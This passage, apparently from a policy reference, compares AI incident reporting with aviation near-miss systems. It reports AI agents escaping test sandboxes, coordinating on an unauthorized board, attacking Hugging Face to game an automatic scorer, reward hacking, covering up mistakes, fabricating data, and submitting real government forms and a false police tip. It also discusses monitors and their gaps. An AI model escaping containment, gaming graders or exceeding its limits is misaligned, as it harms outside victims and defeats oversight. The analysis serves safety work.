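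The responders' decision on 27 June to let the test continue most resembles the shuttle managers' decisions to keep flying. The responders knew that agents were using an unauthorized message board and moving around the network. OpenAI does not give their reasons. The activity may have looked normal once they had traced it to a hacking test, since the agents were supposed to be hacking something. NASA's managers called foam strikes "in-family" for much the same reason.

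OpenAI took the problem more seriously on 5 July. Its staff took the service offline, revoked credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and told the company that made the software. These corrections dealt with one way out of the test environment, but not with why the agents kept looking for one. Tests restarted on 7 July, and on 8 July agents got back on the internet by another route.

Part of the trouble was that information about the message board did not reach the people who could have acted on it. One team had seen the board in late May, and other staff had identified it on 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response in early July were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication. This is close to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*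 says that OpenAI "knew in late May", which was true of one team but apparently not of those leaders.

OpenAI's two accounts differ slightly on how much blame the company accepts. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, says they "should have".

### Normalized deviance or poor communication?

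OpenAI's failure before the breach looks more like a failure to recognise and communicate warning signs than like Vaughan's normalization of deviance. NASA cleared shuttles to fly for years despite burned O-rings. At OpenAI, only about six weeks passed between the late May sighting and the attack, and the report describes one explicit decision, on 27 June, to let a test continue despite the agents' behaviour. That decision could have become a precedent if the agents had done less damage.

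A better candidate for normalization is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a method its developers did not intend. OpenAI calls this a long-standing problem that affects all of the most capable current models, and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen.

Some of the agents' behaviour came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and is rewarded for the successful ones. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later searched its records and found that such probing had increased during a training run for the model mainly responsible for the breach.

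Outsiders had grown used to such behaviour too. In July the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, "We have become numb to all this", though he praised OpenAI for pausing an internal deployment to build better safeguards. OpenAI expected reward hacking but still classed it as a fault and tried to reduce it, whereas NASA had stopped logging O-ring erosion as an anomaly. OpenAI seems to have underestimated how far reward hacking could go when agents had more skill, more time and access to each other's work.

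Difficult tests made this worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those that agents discussed on the message board. Broken tests turned out to be a hazard as well as a measurement problem.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI asked two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

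METR and Redwood also corrected the usual explanation of the attack, given in OpenAI's technical report, that the agents went looking for solutions online. They found that the agents could already produce the answer to any task before they attacked Hugging Face. The agents' main aim there was to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept answers they had not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's summary includes much of this and adds that the effort was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to get past.

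However, OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for what staff saw in May and June and for the decision on 27 June. Press reports such as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* repeat its account without independently confirming it. To find out whether OpenAI had normalized deviance, an investigator would most need to examine the excluded weeks, and would have to interview the people on call.

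### OpenAI's pauses and its new rule for stopping

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests soon after it began investigating the alert of 19 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven the attack. In August it announced a pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. As of 26 August, OpenAI still had its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones, and was slowly resuming other research under new controls. Axios reported that OpenAI had also delayed the release of Astra, its next major model.

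These measures are costly and much broader than the two-day stop in early July. OpenAI said that it was responding to Astra's abilities as well as to the breach. The pauses show that a serious incident can stop work at an AI developer, but they are weaker evidence about whether a near miss can.

OpenAI now has an automated system that reads its models' written reasoning and actions and notifies staff when it detects something dangerous. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, unlike in the teleconference before Challenger's launch. If the rule had applied on 27 June and somebody had rated the alert as severe, the test would probably have stopped.

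The rule will be hard to keep if there are many false alarms. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and the monitor raises a severe alert in one of every 10,000. Staff would get 100 alerts a day, and spending half an hour on each would take 50 hours. They would be under pressure to dismiss alerts quickly or to raise the threshold.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but the breach is not a strong test of the monitor, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the breach to make the monitor better at spotting that kind of behaviour. A stronger test would be whether the monitor catches behaviour that nobody had tuned it to find.

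### OpenAI starts to disclose smaller cases

In early September, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that the agents were its own and that it had not made the episode public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time" to define when and how to share such incidents.

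On 16 September OpenAI described six cases of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its models, including covering up mistakes, making up data and moving files onto the open internet. It also promised that from then on it would investigate and report misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what people intended. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI later reported that its agents had used several US government websites in ways it had not anticipated, though it did not consider any of this a breach.

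Outsiders have also continued to find cases. The research group Transluce recorded a failed attempt to attack a US Department of Education website, apparently by agents linked to OpenAI, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*.

OpenAI's new policy is clearly better than silence, but it came after a discovery by outsiders. It also lets OpenAI choose which cases to publish, so readers can't infer the total number of cases from the six published.

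### Anthropic searches its own records

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, responded to OpenAI's announcement by reviewing records of its own cybersecurity tests. It says the review began on 23 July, two days after the announcement. It stopped all such tests that day, when it saw signs that Claude might have reached the internet. The review covered 141,006 test runs, according to Fortune (2026). By 24 July, Anthropic had identified three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems.

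Anthropic notified the three organizations on 27 July. Neither of the two it reached had noticed anything, so these events might never have been discovered without the review. Unlike United's warning in 1974, OpenAI's account of its failure reached a competitor, which found failures of its own within three days. According to Axios, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

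The tests had gone wrong some time before anyone checked. Anthropic later scanned about 481 million records and in August found a fourth case, dating from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Staff may also have missed earlier signs. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked whether anyone there or at Irregular, its testing partner, saw unusual network traffic before 23 July. He complained that Anthropic had not answered when he first asked.

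Anthropic's explanation broadened over time. At first the cause seemed to be a configuration error. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the real internet. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* admitted that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. A later Anthropic assessment also faulted the model, which tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet and was willing to do harm to complete a task. OpenAI missed this step in early July, when it fixed the software without asking what the agents' behaviour meant. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

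In one of the first three cases, the model stopped its attack when it recognized that the target was real. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that Anthropic found this encouraging but wanted more testing before drawing conclusions. That caution seems right, because the model's decision to stop was the last defence in that case, and nothing similar stopped the attacks in the other two.

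### The visa applications and the false police tip

On 9 October Anthropic published more cases, which it considered less serious. In one, the company had asked an unreleased model to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice form failed to open or closed by accident, the model went to the real website and submitted the real form. This happened repeatedly, and the US State Department said it had received 20 visa applications. All were incomplete, and the department processed none of them.

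In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a website that collects tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. It submitted a message claiming to have seen someone who matched a description, and left the name and contact fields blank. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

Both cases took much longer to come to light than the Hugging Face breach.

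| Case | Event | Developer found out | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 |
| Visa applications | May and August, with conflicting reports of the year | Late September 2026 | 8 October 2026 |
| False police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 7 October 2026 |

The fake police tip went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic took another nine to report it. Philadelphia's police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Most of the delay came before the tip was detected, so a strict deadline for notifying people after discovery would have saved only about a week.

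News reports disagree about when the visa applications arrived, and the date affects what can be concluded about Anthropic. *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026), from the conservative outlet PJ Media, cites a State Department official as saying that 19 arrived in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* says that one arrived in May 2026 and the other 19 that August. If the first account is right, most of the applications went unnoticed for about 13 months. If the second is right, Anthropic's model sent most of them after the company had stopped its cybersecurity tests because of unintended internet use. The July correction would then have been too narrow, much as Marshall's launch constraint covered the shuttle's nozzle joint but not its field joint.

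Anthropic said the October cases had "minimal real-world impact". That appears to be true, but not because of Anthropic's own safeguards. PJ Media reports that the website's spam filter caught the false tip before any detective saw it, and the visa forms failed because they were incomplete. A more convincing tip or a complete application might have got further. Judging the cases by their impact alone would repeat the mistake Dillon and Tinsley found in people who rated a lucky manager.

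How Anthropic found the cases suggests that it at least partly avoided that mistake. It first searched for incidents as serious as those it had reported in July, and when it found no more, it looked for milder ones. According to a company statement in HuffPost Greece, it then decided to cut off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detected such behaviour. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* describes the restriction more narrowly, as covering some types of access.

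The White House responded to the disclosures by telling AI companies that they must report such incidents immediately. In late October Anthropic filed to go public (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Future shareholders may not welcome candour about small failures, so the company may become less willing to keep looking for them.

### How many small failures there are

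In May 2026, two months before the breach, METR published a report on AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments or covering their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It was therefore publicly known that agents could escape from tests when OpenAI's responders let the ExploitGym run continue in June.

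In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or other safeguards, according to unnamed sources in an Axios report cited by Mother Jones. Most of the results were not public, and none of the incidents was known to have caused tangible harm.

The figures of 44 and tens of thousands count different things, so they do not show how much incidents grew over the summer. METR documented selected cases from four companies, while the larger figure apparently covers anything the two developers' searches found. A model that ignores a minor restriction during a test could be included in one count and not the other. As with reports to ASRS, such counts mainly establish a minimum number of incidents.

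Incident rates are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's first search covered only cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000. A later search took in a vast number of other records and brought the total to four incidents in about 481 million records, or one in 120 million. The second rate is more than 2,500 times lower because the search included so many other records, not because the risk fell by that much. To estimate how often an agent misuses internet access, a developer has to divide the number of incidents by the number of runs in which the agent could have reached the internet.

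### The five questions applied

The table applies the five questions from the start of this reference to three cases. The answers about causes and corrections rely mostly on the companies' own statements.

| Question | OpenAI's warning signs, May to 7 July | Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone record it? | Yes. Staff noticed signs in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | Logs existed, but the review began only on 23 July. Whether anyone noticed earlier is unknown | Logs existed, but Anthropic found the cases only in late September |
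| Did anyone compare it with the original standard? | Unknown for the late May and 27 June decisions | Yes. The tests should have had no internet access | Yes, after discovery. The model should have used a practice form |
| Did anyone find its cause? | Only a software flaw. OpenAI studied the agents' behaviour after the breach | In part. Anthropic blames the configuration, thin defences and the model's behaviour | In part. The practice form failed, but why the model used the real one is unknown |
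| Did anyone make a change and check it? | Yes to the change, but agents got out again on 8 July | Anthropic added defences. How well they work is unknown | Anthropic restricted internet access. The result is unknown |
| Did operation stop while the anomaly stayed unexplained? | No on 27 June, and for only two days in July | Yes, on the day the review began | Not at the time. Anthropic later restricted its internal tests |

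The answers for the false police tip would be nearly the same as for the visa applications. People at OpenAI noticed the anomalies but did not stop for long enough to understand them. Anthropic looked late but then stopped promptly. Better monitoring would help more with Anthropic's problem, while OpenAI also needed someone with the authority to halt a test and a reason to do so.

Anthropic's condition for restoring internet access is demanding if the company takes it literally. The company could test its monitoring by planting examples of forbidden behaviour and counting how many the monitor catches. The monitor would have to catch about 300 randomly chosen examples in a row for the company to be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in 100. But the result would apply only to behaviour like the examples, and someone designing the test in June might not have thought to include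 a visa application.

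## Reporting systems for AI incidents and near misses

In the second half of 2026, an industry coalition, three US agencies and a White House task force each began building a way to report AI failures. The European Union and California already had laws requiring developers to report the most serious ones, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

These schemes serve two purposes. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, defines incident reporting as formally notifying an authority of a qualifying event. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that all of them can learn. ASRS is mainly for information sharing, while the laws mainly require incident reporting, so a developer can comply with them without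 its competitors learning anything.

### An industry exchange modelled on ASRS

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closest to copying ASRS. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other companies drafted it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). The draft opened for comment on 4 August, less than three weeks after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

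Members would report any case in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorization, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects a problem. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". A mistaken belief that the environment was simulated would not exempt an event from reporting either, so the rule would cover Anthropic's tests, in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation.

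Members would have to tell affected organizations as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers that their data may have leaked. Members would publish a preliminary report within 30 days, where appropriate, and an update on the fix within 90 days. The 90-day update, which has no equivalent in ASRS, would make it harder to leave a known hazard unfixed. The public report is a bigger departure from ASRS, which never discloses a pilot's name, whereas a company in SAFE could expect only a few weeks of confidentiality.

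Members would also preserve the agent's prompts, actions and credentials. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's ASRS and that the harness, the software that runs an agent and connects it to its tools, is like an aircraft's flight recorder. His comparisons mix up two parts of aviation safety. ASRS works from people's own accounts, while investigators use flight recorders mainly after accidents. SAFE would combine both kinds of evidence, which could make its reports more reliable than those based on a pilot's memory.

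In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects to who would receive reports under SAFE. He once reported himself to ASRS after misunderstanding a radio call and clipping restricted airspace, because NASA could not punish him and had no commercial interest in the outcome. SAFE has no equivalent of NASA and would be run by its members, with governments as observers. The drafters propose independent governance so that no single company controls the findings, but a developer would still be reporting its worst failures to a body that may include its suppliers and competitors.

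### The federal definition of a control incident

On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for developers who train or test highly capable agents. The document uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures, which may be explicit or implicit, are meant to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The actions need not affect anyone outside the company. A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable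 or imminent risk of doing so".

A federal near-miss is therefore an event that came close to a loss of control, whereas the near misses discussed so far came close to an accident. Anthropic's visa applications did no damage, but they look like a control incident because the model left its practice environment and sent real forms to a government. If a firewall had stopped the model from reaching the live website, the event would probably have been a control near-miss.

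OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Under these definitions, that event would probably have been reportable. The guidance did not exist then, and even if it had, it would not have required a report. But staff deciding whether the event was a control incident would at least have had to compare it with the test's original limits.

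The definition excludes actions that an attacker causes. If hidden text in a web page tricks an agent into sending money, the agencies count the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. Hoefer defends this distinction because an agent obeying an attacker is very different from an agent breaking its limits unprompted. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by the co-founder of a security company, calls it a blind spot. The distinction helps in finding causes, but a developer that counted only control incidents would miss prompt injection, the hazard that Rehberger says the industry is getting used to. Such an attack may still qualify as an ordinary cybersecurity incident under other rules.

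National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* also covers restarting after an incident. Operators should test that their monitors and shutdown mechanisms work, and check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions. They should then document the decision to restart and the remaining risk. A replay of the first escape might not have helped OpenAI in July, when its agents got out again by a different route. A signed statement of remaining risk also doesn't guarantee caution, since NASA's managers produced such statements for years.

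After making any reports the law requires, companies can voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses. NIST's position is somewhat like NASA's in aviation, because it has technical expertise but does not regulate AI developers. The system is still unfinished. The agencies list severity scores as future work, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is still planning how its general guidance should address AI failures and how evidence about them should be shared.

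### The White House process

After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told developers that reporting incidents was a national security duty. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." The announcement, as reported in UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, did not specify any penalties or means of checking compliance.

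According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), the task force adopted its charter in mid-October and gave Emil Michael, a senior defence official, the job of designing a reporting process. Hoefer says the process will cover breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safeguards), so it will be broader than the October guidance. Michael was still working on the protocols with AI companies in November, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Egyptian report based on one by Bloomberg.

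Developers who signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September also promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. A committee to oversee compliance should meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. If auditors have access to internal test records, they could find near misses that a company has overlooked or not disclosed.

### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach

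California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. The law sets the level of catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
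3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI policy research organization GovAI. The first three categories clearly did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth came closer to applying, since the agents had evaded OpenAI's restrictions and tried to fool an automatic scorer. But it required showing that this materially raised the risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgment first.

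A threshold based largely on harm builds outcome bias into the law. If the same agents had reached a hospital's servers and a patient had died, the containment failure would have been the same, but reporting it would have been mandatory. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) uses a broader definition of an incident that includes events that could have caused harm.

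One argument for a high threshold is that a small state office could be overwhelmed by reports of agents ignoring minor instructions, much as hospitals were by reports of routine falls. But a lower threshold could still be narrow. A rule that covered only unauthorized access to another organization's systems would have required reports of the Hugging Face breach and all four of Anthropic's known intrusions, without requiring one for every odd test result.

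The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines and lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach. However, GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

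New York's amended RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours but largely follows California's definitions, so it probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach either. A U.S. Senate bill would set a 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents at large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
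|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Unauthorized access, leaks, continued probing, some near misses | Four business days | Draft, open for comment since August |
| Federal guidance | Control incidents and near-misses | None binding | Published, voluntary |
| White House process | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents | "Immediately" | Protocols still under negotiation in November |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Act in force, code voluntary |
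| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

### Comparison with aviation

The next table compares the more developed schemes with ASRS. It leaves out the White House process, whose details are not settled, and New York's, which has not started.

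| | Receiver | Near misses | Protection of the reporter | Removal of identity | Expert analysis | Lessons for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | NASA | Yes | FAA ignores the report and may waive a penalty | Before the report leaves NASA | Veteran pilots, controllers and mechanics | Alerts, newsletter, public database |
| SAFE | The exchange itself | Some | No legal protection | Planned | Planned | Recommendations and reusable tests planned |
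| Federal guidance | NIST and NSA | Yes | None promised | None promised | Not settled | Companies publish where appropriate |
| EU | The EU's AI Office, which is also the regulator | Not required | Confidentiality, but no immunity | None promised | By the regulator | No duty to share routinely |
| California | State emergency office | Rarely | Exempt from public-records law, but no immunity | In yearly summaries | By the state office | Yearly summaries from 2027 |

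Removing identities from reports will be harder for AI than for aviation, because there are many thousands of airline pilots but only a handful of companies that train the most capable models. With five developers, a random guess at which one sent an anonymous report would be right a fifth of the time, and a description of the model's abilities or the test would often identify the developer. SAFE's draft lists removing identities as a principle, but nobody has put it into practice, according to TinyFish's industry newsletter *What the evidence list actually defines*. The exchange could publish only the general lesson or wait to combine several similar cases, but either approach would make its warnings vaguer or slower.

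Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential but making their lessons public, with only narrow, documented and temporary exceptions. The company involved could correct errors and point out dangers in publishing, but someone else would decide. That is sensible, because a company can easily mistake its own embarrassment for a security risk. Public lessons would also reach people outside SAFE who run openly available models and would otherwise repeat mistakes that its members already understood.

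A larger difference is that ASRS protects individuals, while the AI schemes mostly address companies. A pilot can tell NASA about a mistake without asking the airline. Suppose that one of the responders who let OpenAI's test continue on 27 June doubted that decision the next day. None of these schemes is set up to take a confidential account of the mistake from that person and pass the lesson to other developers. California prohibits developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal channel. These rules help an employee who wants to expose a grave risk more than one who wants to admit they were wrong to approve something.

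AI engineers have no licence that a regulator could suspend, so the kind of immunity the FAA offers would mean little to them. Their careers depend on their employers, which makes the European aviation regulation a closer model, because it stops employers from penalizing staff for honest mistakes they report. An AI scheme could combine such a rule with an outside body that receives the reports, although developers would worry about staff disclosing trade secrets.

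### GovAI's recommendations and METR's call for investigations

GovAI's brief blames the existing rules both for letting incidents go unreported and for failing to turn the reported ones into lessons. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Governments should extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. The rules should include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
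3. Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Developers should make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
5. Regulators should specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Governments should try out safe harbor arrangements to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Developers should have to plan how to fix failures, someone should check that they did, and the whole industry should learn the lessons.

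The fourth recommendation would have helped Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, the company had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI recognized the attackers as its own agents. The seventh recommendation is the most important, because a well-documented hazard can persist if nobody has to report back on the fix, as the 12-year delay over the Washington helicopter route showed.

The third overlaps with a proposal METR made soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach. METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least closely reviewing the investigations. Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning changed, and whether it deceived people or worked with other agents. They would also ask whether the agent would have gone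 further in other circumstances.

The outside investigators would then look for the origin of the behaviour. Some stage of reinforcement learning might have rewarded it, or it might have appeared suddenly. They would also judge whether the developer's planned fix addressed the cause. METR says they would need to run the models involved, read complete records of what the agents did, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Where possible, they should also run ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes.

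In aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects many short accounts, while the National Transportation Safety Board spends a year or more investigating a single crash. AI has no permanent equivalent of either. METR later investigated the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI limited the period it could study to one week. METR depends on developers for access and has run pilot projects with several of them, so it is not well placed to insist on a broader investigation. A law could set the scope of an investigation, whereas a research organization has to negotiate it with the developer.

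METR acknowledges that full investigations could take weeks or months, so someone will have to choose which incidents to investigate. Choosing by the amount of damage would miss events like the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, so an investigation board should be able to select a harmless escape by an AI agent if the agent used a new method.

### Why companies hold back, and whether safe harbor would help

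Hoefer explains that candour is risky for a company because a useful report contains the facts that plaintiffs, regulators and prosecutors need to prove the company was at fault. These include what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short.

SAFE would not remove this risk. Its draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", according to TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, so someone suing a member could ask a court for the detailed records the member kept for SAFE. National Law Review notes that the federal guidance does not address privilege, the legal rule that keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. It recommends running incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This is reasonable for the company, but it gives lawyers more say over what other developers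 get to read.

The US government has sent mixed signals. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* reports that on 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement on AI. That same month, the White House task force urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, and perhaps longer, so that AI developers would report serious ones, according to an unnamed official quoted by Bloomberg and relayed by Shorouk News. This recommendation does not legally guarantee companies protection, and it is unlikely to bind private plaintiffs or foreign regulators.

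A simple model shows when safe harbor would change a company's decision. Suppose a company discovers an incident that nobody else knows about. Reporting it would bring a liability of L, of which a safe harbor removes the share s. If the company stays silent, outsiders find out with probability q, and it then pays L plus a penalty K for concealment. Reporting is cheaper when

(1 − s)L < q(L + K)

Suppose an incident carries a liability of $10 million, and a company that conceals it has a one in ten chance of discovery and faces no added penalty. Concealment then costs $1 million on average, so a safe harbor has to remove more than 90 percent of the liability to make reporting cost less. With a $15 million penalty for concealment, the average cost of concealment rises to $2.5 million, and removing a little over 75 percent is enough. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would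 hardly change the 90 percent threshold.

The figures are invented, and real companies also care about their reputations and about doing the right thing. But the model suggests that partial protection will do least to encourage reports of the near misses that outsiders are least likely to discover, which are the ones a reporting system most needs to capture. ASRS avoids this problem by ensuring that pilots have almost nothing to lose by reporting.

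The FAA's failure to get any reports in 1975 supports the view that protection matters. But OpenAI and Anthropic have published failures without any safe harbor, and an Nvidia executive told Axios that companies had shown "very little pushback" over SAFE. Those disclosures mostly came after outsiders had found something or when the whole industry was under scrutiny. The chance of discovery was therefore high, and the disclosures do not show that companies would report as freely when discovery is less likely.

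Safe harbor cannot help a company report incidents it has not noticed. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, and a promise of immunity would not have shortened that delay. Safe harbor would also do little for a company that fears bad publicity before a share sale more than it fears a lawsuit.

In a comment on Accascina's essay, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get, given how many containment failures had just become public. He added that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without waiting for the pilot's report, while an AI overseer relies on what the company provides. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least create a common record where none existed.

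A narrow safe harbor would partly meet the first objection. If a company reported an incident promptly and honestly, regulators could promise not to use the report as evidence against it. They could still use logs and other evidence they had obtained independently, much as the FAA can still use radar data. Victims such as Hugging Face would keep their right to compensation, and the protection would not cover recklessness or concealment. Because the company would still face more liability than a pilot does, the model implies that the safe harbor would also need a substantial penalty for concealment.

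### What public databases can and cannot show

Until reporting systems produce their own records, researchers rely heavily on public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, both of which draw largely on news reports. These collections can show that a kind of failure has happened, who was affected and what the company said about it. A developer planning a new test can search them for earlier cases and check whether its own design has the same weakness.

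Incident databases built from news reports are poor at showing near misses, because a failure that hurts nobody rarely makes the news. Anyone who learned only from such a database would be like the Challenger engineers who looked only at the flights with damaged O-rings. Flores mentions the escape of an AI agent called ROME at the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall caught it, staff at first took it for an ordinary security problem, and the company described it in a few lines of a long technical paper. By his account, the press did not report it for months.

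As with ASRS, the number of entries does not measure the rate of failure. It can rise simply because journalists become more interested in AI or a company publishes a batch of old cases. The count also depends on who compiles it. The TechRadar article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October 2026, but its own tally, which includes other documented instances, is more than 80.

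Estimating the total from the overlap between two databases, as with the hospital errors, would not help much, because both draw on the same news reports and so are not independent. A confidential system like SAFE could provide a more independent list. If most of the incidents its members reported had never appeared in the press, researchers would have some idea of how much the public databases miss.

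## Whether small AI failures can teach as near misses do in aviation

A warning from United's crew could have saved TWA 514 because both crews flew to the same runway with the same chart. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models every few months, and the next model may fail in a different way. But an AI agent usually leaves a much fuller record of its mistakes than a pilot does, and a developer can correct every copy of a model at once. People who have studied the incidents of 2026 disagree about whether the industry is learning from them, and whether it can rely on getting more warnings before a much worse failure.

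### Why AI failures might be easier to learn from

Developers log much of what their agents do, so they can search for failures that nobody noticed at the time. Anthropic found three intrusions this way in 141,006 old test runs. An airline can't search its past flights for a chart that somebody misread without consequence. This advantage has the best evidence, but it depends on somebody reading the logs. A fourth case went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for about seven months.

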